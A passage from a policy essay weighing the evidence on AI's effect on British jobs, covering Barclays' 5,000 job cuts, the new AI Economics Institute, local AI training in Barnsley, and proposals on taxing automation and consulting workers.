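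Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no widespread displacement, but put the employment gap for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI at 19%.

The weak economy is the main rival explanation in Britain. In January, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) also found fewer new vacancies in exposed occupations, but cited analysis suggesting that broader economic conditions contributed more to the rise in youth unemployment. LinkedIn reached a similar conclusion about weak hiring in Britain and the EU, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn data shows EU hiring*.

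AI has probably reduced some hiring, especially of beginners, without yet reducing the number of people in work. Employers find it easier and cheaper to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. If this is right, some of the people harmed have not lost a job. A graduate who applies for 80 posts and gets none receives no redundancy pay, and no company announces it as a job loss.

### How far Barclays blames AI

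On 22 October, two days before the Treasury announced its package, Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce worldwide. It had cut about 1,000 by the end of June and planned to cut the other 4,000 by the end of December, according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). The bank gave no regional breakdown, but Cameron (2026) reported in *AI is coming for bankers* that the changes would affect the British business most.

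Anna Cross, the finance director, said that about 60% of the restructuring related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". The 60% figure is not a measure of AI's share of the cuts. *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) also reports her saying that better technology for customers had reduced call centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that the bank had cut the number of employees per branch by about as much.

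Reporters asked Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, how many of the job cuts were directly due to AI. He gave no number, but called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". He said that investment in technology and simpler processes were driving "the bulk of the efficiency gains", and that AI might matter more in future, according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026).

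Sharon Graham, leader of the union Unite, accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse to get rid of loyal staff. She wanted employers to retrain people so they could stay. Barclays is investing £150 million in its employees' skills by 2030. But it had also just reported a 12% rise in quarterly profit and a further £500 million share buyback, so it could have afforded to retrain more of them.

The case is good evidence that AI has begun to affect decisions about jobs at a large British employer, but not of how many jobs AI has eliminated, which even the chief executive would not say. A company may exaggerate the role of AI to impress investors, or play it down to avoid a row with a union. Ministers therefore can't measure AI's effect on jobs by adding up companies' announcements.

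### The AI Economics Institute

In March, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced an institute to measure these effects (Learmouth, 2026, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*). The Treasury and the science department launched it in June, with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair. It absorbed the government's Future of Work Unit. At the committee's July hearing, the Labour MP Justin Madders complained that little about the unit's work had appeared apart from a press release in January.

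In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) notes that current estimates mostly concern what AI could do. It wants to find out how deeply firms have built AI into their work, and what happens to their workers' tasks, wages and movement between jobs. It will compare regions, income groups and levels of education. It will also study how AI affects the division of income between workers and the owners of capital, and model how different rates of AI progress could affect employment and the public finances.

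The institute hopes to use tax records and official surveys, and it inherits an agreement to use LinkedIn's data. By combining sources, it could answer questions that it couldn't answer from any one source. For instance, tax records might show that accountancy firms were employing fewer people under 25, and data from an AI company might then show whether those firms started using AI before or after the fall.

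Much of this depends on goodwill. The institute has a statement of collaboration with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in its conclusions. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists 33 organisations that have agreed to share what they know about AI in the workplace. The list includes HSBC and NatWest but not Barclays. Organisations that volunteer may be unusually confident about how they treat their staff, which would make the results too favourable.

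The institute is not fully independent either. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) promises it enough autonomy to move quickly, on the model of AISI, but it sits inside government, and live policy questions will shape its research. It will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, so ministers could withhold awkward findings. A commitment to publish the main figures on dates fixed in advance, as the Office for National Statistics does, would make withholding them much harder.

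The institute does not set policy, so its findings will matter only if a minister acts on them. If it found that firms exposed to AI were keeping older staff but hiring fewer beginners, the government could subsidise first jobs. If it found that wages were shrinking as a share of national income, the Treasury would have a reason to look again at tax. The factory inspectors' reports helped build the case for stricter laws in the 1840s, so a body that mainly gathers evidence can still be worth having. But collecting several years of data would take too long to help a school leaver looking for work in 2027.

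### What local training offers

The October package includes £30 million for local AI partnerships with mayoral authorities. Barnsley, in South Yorkshire, gives some idea of what such training can involve. The government made it Britain's first "Tech Town" in February, and in November four projects there won a total of just over £800,000, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

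Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and care staff for taster sessions. The company Atheni will train 140 people, most of them 40 or older, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. They will learn to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork. A third project will help 100 residents, including young people and women returning to work, to use AI on problems that local businesses face. The fourth will support 20 small businesses.

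The projects are practical and cheap, and £30 million would pay for about 37 similar sets. They should suit a builder who hates paperwork. They offer less to someone whose whole job disappears, because a taster session cannot replace a salary or qualify them for a different profession. Barnsley's more substantial scheme for people entering work provides six months of training with paid placements.

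The national effort reaches more people but offers each of them less. By June people had completed more than 1.7 million courses under the AI Skills Boost programme, which aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. Someone who takes three courses is counted three times in the first figure, and neither figure measures whether anyone got a better job. The June adoption package was worth more than £200 million, but half of it was for matching British companies with British AI. Spreading AI faster may raise productivity, but it may also mean that some workers need help sooner.

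Eastern Eye described Narayan's example of a successful move, a young hairdresser in Newcastle. Sage software identified her customer service skills, and she became an apprentice in AI procurement on a higher salary. But *Nine Raters, One Index* rates personal services as far less exposed to AI than professional and clerical work, so she may have moved into a job that AI can do more easily than her old one.

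### Testing the promise against the money

Workers could bear the cost of AI in several ways, and the government's help covers some of them much better than others.

| What could happen to a worker | What the government offers | What the worker may still bear |
|---|---|---|
| The job stays but needs new skills | Free courses and local training | Time spent learning |
| The job disappears | Ordinary redundancy rights and benefits; a pilot in Barnsley that helps people find and apply for jobs | Most of the lost pay |
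| A first job never appears | An AI apprenticeship; paid placements in Barnsley | Months or years of lower earnings |
| Software monitors the worker or influences pay | A consultation | The effects, until any new rules begin |

The institute's £23 million and the partnerships' £30 million make up about 8% of the package. Barclays plans to spend nearly three times their combined total on its own employees' skills. If 10,000 people lost jobs that paid £35,000 a year and each took a year to find similar work, they would lose £350 million in wages, more than either the combined total or Barclays' planned spending.

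A fair assessment of the promise would also count the support Britain had before it, alongside the October package. That support consists of unemployment benefits, jobcentres and compulsory redundancy pay for employees with two years' service, and it replaces only part of a typical office salary. Taken literally, the promise would require something closer to insurance against lost wages, which ministers have not offered.

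Narayan has promised less at other times. In September he told The Sunday Times that he could not promise an easy transition, and in November he said the government would "not leave people to navigate this new era alone". The courses and pilots might be enough to keep the November promise, but they fall well short of ensuring that working people never bear the cost.

### Tax and a say at work

In July the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI argued that the tax system makes the problem worse, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. The MP said Britain taxes income from work far more heavily than income from capital, which gives firms a reason to automate jobs rather than employ people. As income shifts from wages to profits, the government would also have less money for public services.

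Employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, shows how this works. At the rates that applied from April 2025, a company paid about £4,500 on a £35,000 salary and nothing on a £35,000 software subscription. But the incentive varies between industries. Most companies can reclaim the VAT on software, whereas banks generally can't reclaim much of it, because most financial services are exempt. A bank could therefore pay up to £7,000 in VAT on the same subscription, more than it would save in national insurance, so the tax argument applies less to Barclays than to a marketing agency.

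The MP wanted a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, along with training and job subsidies for the people affected. The government could also extend the 2% digital services tax to AI companies and raise the rate. The levy on replacing workers would be hard to collect, because Barclays could say that AI was only a secondary reason for its job cuts, and the tax office would have to work out which of the 5,000 jobs Barclays owed money for. Changing the balance between taxes on wages and profits would avoid that problem, though higher taxes on capital might discourage some useful investment.

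The MP also supported demands from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most large British unions. The TUC wants employers to have a duty to disclose their use of AI, and workers to have a right to be consulted and to negotiate over how employers introduce it.

Ministers have made only limited commitments. They say workers should have a voice, and on 8 July they opened a consultation on technology that employers use to monitor staff or make decisions about them. When Madders asked whether the government planned to legislate against unequal bargaining power, Dearden pointed to the consultation, whose options range from statutory guidance to regulation. The October package included neither the levy nor a wider digital services tax.

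The duty to disclose would cost the Treasury little and help both the institute and the unions. Barclays would have to explain how it uses AI, as HSBC and NatWest have volunteered to do. Officials could then check companies' claims about AI and jobs, which would give them powers a little closer to those of the inspectors Narayan admires.
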